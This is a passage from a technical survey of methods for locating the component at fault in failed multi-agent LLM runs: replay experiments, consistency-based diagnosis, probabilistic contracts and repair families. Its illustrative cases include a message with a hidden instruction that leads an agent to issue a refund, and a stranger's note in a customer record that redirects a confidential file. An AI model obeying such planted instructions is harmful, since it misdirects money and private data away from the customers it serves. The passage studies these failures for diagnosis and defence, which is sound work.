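According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro* objects that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the part before an injected fault may change. The entry for AgenTracer reflects this objection, but nobody has published a figure for how often that part changes.

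ReplayRCA is the only one of the five that compares each edit with an unedited restart at the same step. It restores a simulated back office, executes the replacement action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score, called causal repair, is

success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs from tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. When they restarted these runs at random steps without changing the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. If every continuation had that chance of succeeding without a fix, a harmless step would count as causal 62% of the time under CausalFlow's rule and 19% of the time under DoVer's. CausalFlow and DoVer ran on other tasks, so their true rates are unknown.

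This makes the repair rates of DoVer and CausalFlow hard to interpret. DoVer's edits led to success in 17.6% of continuations on two sets of web tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on math problems. Chance probably doesn't explain all of these successes, since two generic methods of revising an answer repaired none of 26 failures from one of the harder sets. However, neither method restarted the agent from the middle of its run.

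CausalFlow repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures, but not all of these repairs were tested by rerunning the agent. On the two web-search benchmarks, a language model instead predicted whether the edited run would succeed. The model proposing repairs also had access to the correct answer, though its prompt included an instruction not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate on one of the web-search benchmarks by 21 percentage points, from 21.9%.

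Having the model decide again, as Causal Agent Replay does, can make an earlier step look responsible for a later decision. Suppose an agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Restarting at the lookup may prevent the refund, but only because the agent then makes the refund decision again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome by more than chance. In this example that is the decision to refund, because restarting after it no longer prevents the refund. The rule found the right step in an artificial three-step model with a known answer, but Shah has not tested its accuracy on real failures. It would also miss a fault that never varies. If R always returns the same stale record and L always copies it, asking L to decide again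 changes nothing, and the engineer has to replace R's answer instead.

ReplayRCA gives the best evidence that testing a diagnosis provides information that reading the log does not. In one item, an agent handling a late delivery failed to send the customer an adequate email. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email, and each time the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five with its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed in all five continuations, although it had succeeded in three of five with the original refund. Someone reading only the log could have found either diagnosis plausible.

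Grok 4.7 scored highest, with replacements that raised the success rate by 51.3 points across 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the same step as most other models. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the ranking by improvement in success rate, so agreement among judges was a weak guide to which diagnoses worked.

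Canale and Soulis point out that an effective repair doesn't have to be at the source of the failure. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an engineer can fix the outcome either by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment. Correcting a component's input is more useful for finding the faulty component than correcting its output. In the office assistant, if L writes the right command once it has the right address from R, then L can do its part, and R is the more likely source of the failure.

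A failed repair can also identify a component. DoVer classifies a theory as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but made little or no progress, and as inconclusive if they could not carry it out. On the harder web tasks, about 60% of its tests were inconclusive. Ma and colleagues looked into why and found that the web-browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and could not read PDFs. After they fixed both problems, DoVer could repair three failures on which its tests had been inconclusive.

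### Cost and actions that cannot be undone

The failed runs in ReplayRCA average 66 steps. Testing one replacement at every step, with five continuations from the edited step and five from the original, would take 660 continuations for a run of that length. Testing only the three steps that a log-reading localizer ranks highest would take 30.

The agent's software also has to support replay. Ma and colleagues report that adding checkpoints to two frameworks took considerable engineering work. CausalFlow requires agents to write their work as labeled steps. On grade-school math problems, an agent working this way had 75.0% accuracy before repairs, compared with 88.1% for a model answering freely. The repairs only raised the agent's accuracy to the same 88.1%.

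Replay is also less useful as agents become more reliable. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeatable failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which usually succeeded at their tasks. They found only three in 210 attempts, and when they restarted those runs without changes, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, which left little room for an edit to improve the result.

Some actions can't be repeated safely. Rerunning the office assistant with its real email tool could send the customer's file to the wrong person again. Engineers usually avoid this by simulating the tool, and Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools. But if the real tool swapped the address, simulating it would remove the fault the engineer was looking for.

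Returning recorded responses avoids repeating the action but may leave the environment in the wrong state. If the agent created a calendar entry before the chosen step, SymTrace returns the recorded confirmation without creating the entry again. A later live step that opens the entry will fail for a reason unrelated to the original problem. Luan and colleagues say that the environment must be reset or restored in such cases, but they did not exclude affected runs from their 536.

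ReplayRCA also tests intervening before an irreversible action, which would be better than diagnosing the failure afterward. A supervising model reviews each refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment before it happens and may replace one action per run, with no information about whether the run will fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when diagnosing finished failures, but by 30.6 points when supervising the same runs live. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference.

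### Repairs that work for one model and not another

Engineers often test a repair with a different model from the one that failed, because the other model is cheaper, more capable or easier to control. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) measured the downside of this practice. They took 60 failures by a small agent built on Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and listed possible replacements for single steps. They then compared which repairs came out best when different models continued the run.

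With five reruns per candidate, choosing by the agent's own reruns raised the success probability by 0.71 more than choosing at random. Choosing by reruns of Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family, lost 0.25 of that advantage. Extra reruns of the larger model helped little, and 20 per candidate were no better than two of the agent's own. Making the agent always pick its most likely next word, which engineers do to get repeatable results, also led to worse choices, with losses of 0.08 to 0.13 across two agents.

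The larger model sometimes needed help at a different step than the smaller one. In one failure, the smaller model's best repair was to go to the fridge at the first step. The larger model succeeded from that step without help and benefited from the same action only at step 20. Liao and Liang reran the 37 failures on which the two models' best repairs differed. The smaller model's success rate was 33 percentage points higher with its own best repair than with the larger model's, and the larger model's was 18 points higher with its own.

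An upgraded version of the same agent was even worse at choosing repairs for the original. Liao and Liang trained the 7B agent on repairs that had worked for it, then used the trained version to choose repairs for the original. This lost 0.55 to 0.60 of the gain, because repairs that made a large difference to the original made little difference to the trained version. The trained version no longer needed a repair at roughly three-quarters of the points where the original had needed one. A team that updates L should therefore retest old diagnoses before acting on them. If a vendor withdraws the version that failed, nobody can properly test that failure again.

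These experiments used small models, and the losses were not always large. On a set of customer-service tasks, the loss from choosing with another model was only 0.03, but the gain from choosing carefully was just 0.10. Testing with the agent itself need not take many reruns. In ALFWorld, three per candidate did nearly as well as five.

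## Whether a language model can have a component model

The replay experiment on the office assistant showed that an old message had misled L. It didn't show whether L was at fault, because that depends on what L should do when a conversation contains an old address. Consistency-based diagnosis assumes that someone has already specified what each component should do, as an adder's designer does by writing F = X + Y. A similar rule for L may specify the wrong output, hold on most runs but not all, or stop holding when the rest of the prompt changes. It may also describe a model that does several other jobs in the same system.

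The basic difficulty predates agents. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper, points out that people need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the desired behavior in ordinary program logic. If an engineer could state which address L should use in every case, that statement would be most of a program that the assistant could run instead of L.

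### A note in the customer's record

Suppose R returns the customer's record with the current address in the address field. Further down, the record contains a note asking the company to send documents to a different address until June. L follows the note, and T sends the file there.

L's contract in the earlier example requires the address that R returned. On a strict reading, this means the address field, so L broke the contract, although it would have met a looser one that accepted any address in the record. Whether L did the right thing depends on who wrote the note.

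| Who wrote the note | Right place to send the file? | Under the strict contract | Under the loose contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Yes | L is faulty | No conflict |
| A stranger with access to the records | No | L is faulty | No conflict |

Each contract gives the same result in both rows because neither mentions the author. In the first row, the strict contract makes L look faulty for doing what the customer asked. If monitor W also compares the destination with the address field, the method will report {L, W} as the diagnosis even though nothing went wrong. In the second row, the loose contract gives the engineer no reason to suspect L.

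A better contract would have L follow a note only if the customer wrote it and it still applies. But L's input and the trace might both omit the note's author. If they do, the best repair is probably to have the records system label each note with its author.

Writing the requirements out at greater length doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested it in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), using scenarios that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests, and their answers diverged substantially on over 70,000.

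Three models then judged the answers of five OpenAI models against the Spec. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five. In a random sample of scenarios, all five answers failed in 1.1% of cases. Where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five failed in 5.1% of cases, and some of these scenarios involved principles that contradict each other. In other scenarios, very different answers all passed. Each pair of judges agreed on only about 70% of the answers.

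All of these results would complicate a diagnosis. If two rules contradict each other, {L} is a conflict whatever L writes. If the rules allow very different answers, there may be no conflict even when L has chosen badly. And if competent readers interpret a rule differently, the diagnosis depends on who applied it. However, the scenarios were deliberately hard, and all five models passed in 76% of the random sample. Much office work is also easier to specify than a clash between honesty and obedience.

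The Spec has since become even harder to turn into checks that a program could run. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance and explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. Relying on judgment may well be the better way to train a model, but it gives an engineer less to compare L's output with. An example would have helped in a case like the note in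 the customer's record.

### One error does not prove a fault

Now suppose there is no note. P tells L to use the address from R, R returns the current address, and L writes an old one. The right output is clear, and the trace shows that the error arose in L. But the trace doesn't show that L has a defect worth retraining or replacing it for, since even a good model occasionally gets an address wrong.

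A realistic contract for L might therefore require the right address in at least 98% of runs. No number of wrong addresses can logically contradict such a contract, so the engineer has to calculate probabilities instead of looking for conflicts.

Take some invented figures. Before the failure, the engineer thinks there is a 0.05 probability that L is faulty. A sound L picks the wrong address in 0.02 of runs and a faulty one in 0.20. After one error in one run, Bayes' rule gives

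P(faulty | error) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.010 / 0.029 ≈ 0.34

L is probably sound, even though it certainly made the mistake.

More runs make it easier to tell whether L is faulty. Each error multiplies the odds that L is faulty by 0.20/0.02, or 10, and each correct run multiplies them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Three errors in 20 independent runs multiply the starting odds of 0.05/0.95 by 10³ × (0.80/0.98)¹⁷, or about 32. This raises the odds to 1.67, a probability of 0.63.

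| Wrong addresses in 20 runs | Probability that L is faulty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.95 |

An engineer who sees one failure and then 19 correct runs should end up less suspicious of L than before the failure.

These results depend heavily on the assumed error rates. If a sound L gets 5% of addresses wrong instead of 2%, three errors in 20 runs give a probability of only 0.15. The runs also have to be independent, so the engineer needs 20 different requests. If the same conversation were repeated 20 times, a confusing message in it could mislead a sound model every time. A replay experiment, by contrast, holds the request fixed to find out what influenced L.

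By this definition, a sound L still sends one file in 50 to the wrong place. If that is too many, the team should add a check between L and T, even though L is working as well as expected.

### Component models that depend on their surroundings

De Kleer and Brown (1982) required each component model to be true in any device, a rule they called "no function in structure". They had built ENVISION, a program that works out what a device will do from its parts and connections, and they worried that whoever described the parts could include the device's behavior in the description.

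Their example is a light switch. The rule that current flows when the switch is on holds for the switches in most offices, but it fails when two switches are wired in series and the other one is off. In the correct model, current flows if the switch is closed and there is a voltage to drive it.

Diagnosis needs this rule because it uses component models when another component may be broken. With the naive model of the switch, a flat battery would make a working switch look faulty.

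The model "L copies the address that R returned" is naive in the same way. It may hold in tests with short conversations but fail once the history contains three addresses, or once someone adds an unrelated paragraph about tone to P. Applying the contract would then locate the fault in L, even though the change was in the history or P.

L does obey the rule if the whole text it receives counts as its input, because its weights don't change between calls and its behavior depends only on that text, plus some randomness. But the only way to find out what L does with a particular long text is to run L, and we can't use a component model obtained by running L to detect that L is wrong.

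Prompts are harder still, because a prompt has no behavior apart from the model that processes it. Suppose P includes an instruction to use "the address on file". One model might use the address in the customer's record, and another might look for an address in the attached file. The contract for P in the earlier example required only that the text contain a certain instruction. An engineer can check that by reading P, but it doesn't guarantee that L will interpret the instruction correctly. If a vendor upgrades L and files start going to the wrong place, the engineer can blame either the new model's interpretation or P's ambiguity, and changing either L or P might fix the problem.

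Earlier machine-learning systems had the same problem. Sculley and colleagues summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a model learns to compensate for a small error in an input signal. Another team then corrects the signal, and the model performs worse.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that wrote captions for photographs. A detector listed the objects it found in a photograph, a language model turned the list into 500 candidate captions without access to the photograph, and a third component picked the best one. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had written an implausible sentence around it, and the third component had chosen that sentence anyway. Nushi and colleagues concluded that nobody could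 separate the three components' contributions to the error.

Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector wrongly listed a computer as well. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and described a person instead.

Repairing one part can also spoil an output in the multiplier circuit. When M2 and A2 are both faulty and their errors cancel at G, replacing M2 alone changes G from 12 to 14. The engineer can then correct G by replacing A2 as well. But the language model's assumption that people wear glasses more often than teddy bears do is usually right, so it is hard to call it a defect.

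Nushi and colleagues had no component models, so they had people correct each component's output and then ran the rest of the system. The gains were 18% for the detector, 3% for the language model and 27% for the component that picked the caption. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the caption picker. This method is earlier than the replay methods but similar to them, and it works only if people can recognize a good output.

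### One model doing several jobs

De Kleer and Williams multiply the fault probabilities of separate components, which is reasonable for parts that fail independently. But in many agents, the same language model does several jobs under different prompts. Suppose we replace the list of addresses in W with a second call to the model behind L, using its own prompt, Q.

Say that a misleading note fools L in 2% of runs, and that W misses 5% of wrong addresses in general. If the two errors were independent, one file in 1,000 would go astray. But a note that fools the model when it writes the command will often fool it again when it checks the command. If W misses 60% of the cases that fooled L, 12 files in 1,000 go astray. (Again, the figures are invented.)

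An engineer can try to represent the shared cause by listing the underlying model, M, as a component, as the stale records became component D earlier. L and W then become two uses of M. Before anyone reads the trace, the conflicts are {R, P, M, T} for the wrong address and {Q, M} for the missed block. The minimal diagnoses are {M}, {Q, R}, {Q, P} and {Q, T}. If each component has a 0.01 probability of being faulty, M gets about 97% of the probability.

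That is too much. M gets it only because M takes part in everything and a weak fault model lets a faulty M produce any output. The more jobs the model does, the more often it is the simplest explanation for a failure that involves two of them. Most teams can't repair M anyway, so a diagnosis of {M} leaves them waiting for a vendor when rewriting Q might have been enough.

Shared faults also weaken any check that relies on agreement between components. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) studies networks of rain gauges in which dust can block several neighboring gauges at once, so that they all report no rain. Existing methods compare each gauge with its neighbors, and they performed poorly on large clusters of faults because the broken gauges gave the same reading. In the office assistant, W's approval of L's address is weak evidence for the same reason.

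### Replacing rules with probabilities

Rain gauges are a useful test of the reply that component models can be probabilistic. Rainfall is too irregular to predict a gauge's exact reading, but Tematelewo could estimate which readings were likely, given the rest of the network. Three new methods combined such estimates with consistency-based diagnosis. Two of them beat the existing methods at finding clusters of blocked gauges by diagnosing all the gauges together.

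Tematelewo also shows how a hard rule can allow for randomness. A single dry day doesn't show that a rain gauge is faulty, since it can rain at one station and not at another a few kilometers away. But under the thesis's rule, three gauges cannot all be working if one records no rain for several days in a row while the other two record rain every day. The engineer can do the same with L by ruling that a sound L never picks four or more wrong addresses in 20 independent runs. Under the figures above, this rule wrongly classes a sound L as faulty about 6 times in 10,000, and {L} can then serve as an ordinary conflict. However, the rule misses a faulty L 41% of the time. Waiting for more runs would catch more faults, but files would go to wrong addresses in the meantime.

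The harder problem is that being probable is not the same as being correct. Tematelewo notes that a system working properly in an unusual state sets off false alarms, while a faulty system in a common state escapes notice. For example, a blocked gauge that reads zero can go undetected because zero is also the most common correct reading. Similarly, an old address looks as ordinary as a current one, while a customer's real request to use a temporary address looks strange and could set off a false alarm. To do better, the engineer needs L's error rate on cases for which someone has decided the right answers.

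*Practical model-based diagnosis with qualitative possibilistic uncertainty* (Cayrac, Dubois and Prade, 1995) assumes that a full model of correct behavior would take too much work to build for most real systems, except perhaps digital circuits. It models only how disturbances spread. For each component, an engineer records which abnormal inputs will certainly disturb which outputs, which might, and which cannot, with degrees of certainty in between. The method then works backward from the symptoms and ranks highest the causes that would certainly have produced them.

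For the office assistant, a wrong address in the command certainly makes T send the file to the wrong place, while a spelling mistake in the greeting cannot. We can state this without defining good judgment for L. The drawback is that almost anything in L's input might affect its output, and an entry marked "might" can't be used to rule anything out. Cayrac and colleagues also point out that simple monitoring detects that something is abnormal but doesn't identify a set of components that must include a fault, so a separate step has to propose the suspects.

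### Learning normal behavior from data

A team could also have a program learn the component models. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* does this for industrial plants. A neural network trains on readings from normal operation, learns which sensors influence which others, and predicts each sensor's next reading. When a fault occurs, the method treats the sensors with the most bad predictions as symptoms. It follows the influences backward from each symptom until it reaches a sensor that looks normal. It assumes that at least one of the influences along those paths has changed, so together they form a conflict.

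The method then retrains the network on data from the faulty period and ranks the minimal diagnoses by how much each influence has changed. In a simulated chemical plant with a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling system, the top diagnosis was the influence of the cooling-water flow on the reactor's temperature, which is about as good as the sensors allow. Across 20 simulated disturbances, the network detected faults better on average than three competing methods, but it did poorly on four of the weaker disturbances. The evidence for the diagnoses is three case studies in which the top-ranked diagnoses made physical sense.

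This is the clearest demonstration that conflicts can come from a component model nobody wrote. But several of its conditions don't suit L. The method assumes that faults are strong and persistent enough to provide faulty data for retraining, while L may pick a wrong address twice a month. The plant also ran under steady conditions for seven simulated days of training, while an office assistant's requests keep changing.

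The larger difficulty is that the network learns what usually happens. In a plant that is running well, that's a fair guide to what should happen. But if L has followed every note in every record since it went into service, the network learns that following notes is normal, and the method won't flag L for following one written by a stranger. Similarly, if an assistant has always misread P, the network has no period of correct operation to learn from.

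### Letting a language model write the component models

Language models contain a great deal of information about how devices and offices work, so they may be able to supply the missing descriptions. *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?* (Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this within the classical theory. It evaluates three OpenAI models on 23 arithmetic and logic circuits, with the multiplier circuit as an example in the prompts.

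The work had three steps. A model first had to find the smallest sets of equations with one more equation than unknowns. In the multiplier circuit, M1, M2 and A1 form such a set, because they have three equations and two unknowns, X and Y. The model then checked each set against the readings, which the extra equation makes possible, and each set that failed gave a conflict. Finally, it had to list the minimal diagnoses.

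One of the models, o3-mini, had an average F1 score of 0.917 for conflicts and 0.784 for diagnoses. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues gave it the correct input at each step, so these scores don't show how errors would build up from one step to the next. Results varied a lot between runs and got worse for circuits with many diagnoses. Performance was also poor when the readings were consistent, with no conflicts to find, which is worrying because a diagnosis tool should be able to tell whether anything is broken. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet an alternative to diagnosis algorithms.

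The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would surely do better. That improvement matters less than it seems, because a standard solver already does the second and third steps exactly and with little compute. The input also included the circuits' equations, so the experiment tested whether a language model can reason from component models, not whether it can write them.

Sztyber-Betley and colleagues rely on a 2024 project in which a language model reads a diagram of a plant, lists the sensors and writes the equations. The project targeted water-tank systems with standard parts such as pumps and valves. An engineer can check the equations against a textbook or a real tank, because the physics of a tank doesn't depend on who writes it down.

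R and T are like the tank in this respect. A language model can write a contract for T, and a programmer can check it against T's code. There is nothing comparable to check a contract for L against. If the model writing the contract treats following any note in a record as correct behavior for an assistant, it will write the loose contract, and if it is the same model as L, L's behavior will probably match that contract. Human reviewers can catch such mistakes, but then the standard comes from the reviewers.

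### Contracts for the parts that can be checked

The most convincing reply is that a check can catch some of L's errors without a description of everything L should do. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement of what a task should achieve from a way of verifying the result. Someone who can't solve x³ − x = 0 can still check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. The paper applies this distinction to some well-known failures. A car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new car for $1, and a rule that no offer may fall below a set price would have caught the error. A lawyer filed a brief that cited invented cases, and looking up every citation in a database could have caught them.

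Consistency-based diagnosis can use a partial contract like this one as long as it is true. The engineer should take a breach seriously, but the method may miss some conflicts, so the absence of a breach doesn't prove that L is fine.

The remaining requirement is that the contract be true, and a team can sometimes make it true by changing the system. In the note example, the company could decide that only the address field counts and that customers who want a temporary address must change the field themselves. The strict contract would then be correct by definition. Some customers would find this annoying, and a few would miss a file because they left a note instead.

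Asking questions is another way to settle what the right output is. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but names only the cities, and receives the flight time from Italy to France. The agent could have asked which cities the user meant, or stated its assumptions in the answer. If L had to report where it found each address, a program could look up that source and hold the file until the customer confirmed any address that came from a note.

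Randomness needs a different remedy. No strict contract holds for L on every run, but one can hold for L combined with a few lines of code. Suppose the scaffold compares the address in L's command with the address field, has L try again if they differ, and passes the request to a person after a second mismatch. If L errs independently in 2% of attempts, about one request in 2,500 reaches a person. Every address the combined unit passes to T matches the field, which is a contract as strict as an adder's. This contract also satisfies De Kleer and Brown's rule, because the code makes the same comparison whatever else is in the prompt.

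If a wrong address gets through, the fault is in the checking code, not in L. The code can also count the addresses it rejects, which gives the engineer L's error rate over many different requests without extra experiments. A jump in that rate after a change to P or an upgrade of L would be good evidence about where to look.

This works for the address because the records contain the right answer. It can't check whether L attached the right file unless the request names the file in a form that code can compare. For whether L should have sent a confidential file at all after an odd request, there may be no field to compare with, and the only standard may be the opinions of people who might disagree.

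## Whether a failure has one source or several

People can agree on every contract in the office assistant and still disagree about the source of a failure. Suppose the trace shows that R returned an old address and W let the file through. Both broke their contracts, but Who&When and most later benchmarks would still accept only one agent and one step as the answer. Consistency-based diagnosis gives the set {R, W}. An engineer who replays the run gets a third answer, that repairing either component would have kept the file from the stranger.

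### Diagnosis and prevention

The diagnosis {R, W} means that R and W are both faulty. To find out what would have prevented the harm, the engineer has to work out how the run would have ended if some of the faults had been repaired.

| Repaired | What happens to the file | Stranger gets it? | Customer gets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Goes to the old address | Yes | No |
| R | Goes to the current address | No | Yes |
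| W | W blocks it | No | No |
| R and W | Goes to the current address | No | Yes |

Repairing either R or W is enough to keep the file from reaching a stranger. Repairing W doesn't help the customer receive it, however, because W can stop a bad send but can't supply a good address. The diagnosis is {R, W} whichever outcome the company cares about, because it depends on which components broke their contracts.

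A repair may also have to include a component that the diagnosis leaves out. Suppose T ignores the address in L's command and takes the recipient from its own list of recent contacts, which happens to contain the same old address. T's contract requires it to send to the address in the command. Because the two addresses match, T's behavior doesn't conflict with its contract, and the minimal diagnosis is still {R, W}. But repairing R alone no longer gets the file to the customer, because T replaces the correct address with the old one. Repairing T alone doesn't work either, because L's command still contains the old address, so the engineer has to repair both.

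### Joint and alternative repairs

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, propose that a method should return every smallest repair, a collection they call the minimal repair family. Take a set S of messages or actions from the failed run, replace each with a correct version, and rerun what follows several times. Let h(S) be 1 if a large enough share of the reruns succeed and 0 otherwise. With a limit of q changes, the family is

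F = {S : 1 ≤ |S| ≤ q, h(S) = 1, and h(T) = 0 for every proper subset T of S}

If events u and v must both change, the family is {{u, v}}, a joint repair. If changing either one is enough, the family is {{u}, {v}}, a pair of alternative repairs.

A ranking of events by responsibility can't distinguish a failure that takes two changes to fix from one that either change would fix. One standard way to score responsibility is the Shapley value, from game theory. It adds the changes one at a time in every possible order and scores each change by its average contribution when added. If events u and v must both change, whichever change is added second turns failure into success, so each scores ½. If either change is enough, whichever is added first does so, and each again scores ½. An engineer who sees two events tied at ½ can't tell whether to make one change or both.

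Finding the whole family by brute force takes many reruns. A run of 66 steps, the average in Canale and Soulis's tests, contains 2,145 pairs of steps, and rerunning each pair five times would take 10,725 continuations. Li and colleagues reduce the work with a graph of which events fed into which. Their method discards events with no path to the failure and tests each remaining event alone. It then tests pairs of events from different agents, but only if neither event influenced the other and their effects meet later in the run. It skips any pair containing an event that is sufficient by itself, since that pair can't be minimal.

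They tested this on 90 small simulated workflows. A third had a single fault, a third needed two or more repairs together, and a third could be repaired in more than one way.

| Method | Joint-repair cases solved | All cases solved | Mean replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event and every pair | 100% | 100% | 56.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 25.3 |
| Pairs chosen by closeness in the log | 10% | 70% | 14.4 |
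| Single events only | 0% | 66.7% | 10.7 |
| Top two events by Shapley value | 100% | 33.3% | 3,285.3 |

Testing events one at a time solved none of the joint cases. The Shapley ranking solved all of them, but only because it always returned two events, which was wrong for the other two types of case.

The result for single events matters for replay methods that edit one step at a time. When a failure needs two repairs, an engineer who tests each repair separately may reject two correct diagnoses.

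The perfect score came under favorable conditions. Li and colleagues gave the method a correct replacement for every message it might change, which an engineer with a real failure usually lacks. The method also needs an accurate graph. When they hid 10% of the graph's links, the share of families it recovered exactly fell to 0.552, averaged over the three types, though at least one correct repair was still fully visible in 73.3% of cases.

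The method can't handle a joint repair in which one faulty event feeds into the other. Li and colleagues included 30 such cases as a check, and the method returned no answer on any of them, as intended. That restriction excludes many ordinary agents. In the office assistant, R's answer feeds into L's command, which feeds into T's send, so the method would never test R and T as a pair.

A pilot in the same paper used a small but real language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to play all four agents in 24 arithmetic tasks. The method recovered every family with 10 model calls per case, compared with 21 for exhaustive search. An LLM judge that read only the failed log got a third of the families right and none of the joint ones. Both tests used equal numbers of each type of failure, so they don't show how often deployed agents need joint repairs.

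### Causes of a contradiction and causes of a harm

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality gives precise terms for causes that work only in combination. A fact is a counterfactual cause of an outcome if changing that fact alone changes the outcome. It is an actual cause if changing it changes the outcome once certain other facts have changed too, provided that those other changes were not enough by themselves. Responsibility, a measure that Hana Chockler and Halpern added, is

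1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed.

Leopoldo Bertossi's *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* illustrates this with a program that reads four binary inputs and outputs 0 or 1. Flipping the first input alone changes the output, so that input has a responsibility of 1. Flipping the second input changes the output only if the third and fourth are flipped too, so its responsibility is ⅓.

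Bertossi then applies the theory to diagnosis, treating the assumptions that components work as the facts that can change and the contradiction between those assumptions and the observations as the outcome. The actual causes are the members of the minimal diagnoses, as in the contract example. For each component, the other members of its diagnosis are the changes that must accompany its own. A component that is a diagnosis by itself is a counterfactual cause. In the multiplier circuit, M1 and A1 each have a responsibility of 1. M2, M3 and A2 each have ½, because they appear only in the double faults {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

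In the original office assistant example, the trace leaves {R, W} as the only minimal diagnosis, so R and W score ½ each. But if the outcome is that the stranger receives the file, each scores 1 under the same formula, because repairing either one alone prevents that outcome.

The scores differ because the engineer is changing different things. In Bertossi's setting, it stays fixed that the file went to the old address, and the engineer revises assumptions about the components until they fit that observation. In a replay, the engineer changes R's answer, and the file goes somewhere else. Bertossi's result therefore doesn't show that repairing the components in a minimal diagnosis would have prevented the harm, and a successful repair of R in a replay doesn't show that W is working.

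The responsibility score is also a poor measure of how suspicious a component is. Before the engineer reads the trace, the minimal diagnoses are {R, W}, {L, W} and {T, W}. All four components score ½, even though W is certainly faulty and R, L and T might not be.

Bertossi also uses a small logic circuit to show how a diagnosis program can answer questions about prevention. The engineer assumes that the circuit's gates work, replaces the observed output with the opposite one, and treats each input as a component that takes the opposite value when it is "faulty". Each minimal diagnosis is then a minimal set of input changes that would have produced the opposite output. This works because the engineer can calculate the circuit's output for any input, whereas with L, the engineer has to run the model to learn the output.

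### How far annotators agree

Datasets of labeled failures give some idea of how often people agree on the source. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduced MP-Bench, a set of 289 failed runs in which three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. *ReCast* used three language models to label its training data.

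| Dataset | Labeled by | Agreement before discussion or review |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Three experts | About 20% disagreement in votes on uncertain labels |
| TraceElephant | Three experts | Alpha of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step |
| SymFail | Three people | All three chose the same step in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9% |
| MP-Bench | Three experts | Different steps in up to about 60% of cases |
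| ReCast-2K | Three language models | All three agreed in 51% of cases and two in 23%, and the other 26% went to people |

These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which dataset has the clearest failures. The SymFail annotators practiced together on examples, and most of the steps they chose were near the start of the run, which probably made agreement easier. The MP-Bench annotators received no guidance on what makes a good strategy, and they could mark any number of steps.

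Annotators can also agree on the step but disagree about what went wrong there. In SymFail, each label included the step, its type, a main symptom category and any other categories that applied. All three annotators gave the same complete label in only 39.2% of cases. In 100 of the 536 cases, Luan and colleagues adopted a final label that none of the three had proposed.

Some of the disagreement is about what the agents should have done. In an example from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. Because the analysts have different component models in mind, they blame different steps in the same log, and reading it more carefully wouldn't necessarily bring them to agree.

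Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failures from Who&When and judged 14 of the labels uncertain, for several reasons. Nine of the runs contained several attempts at the task, each of which could have its own decisive mistake. In five, the problem was coordination between agents. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. In one run, the agents made four attempts to find a web page, first by scrolling and then through a calendar. During the second attempt, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated one and didn't report the problem. Both agents made a mistake, so it would be arbitrary to blame only one.

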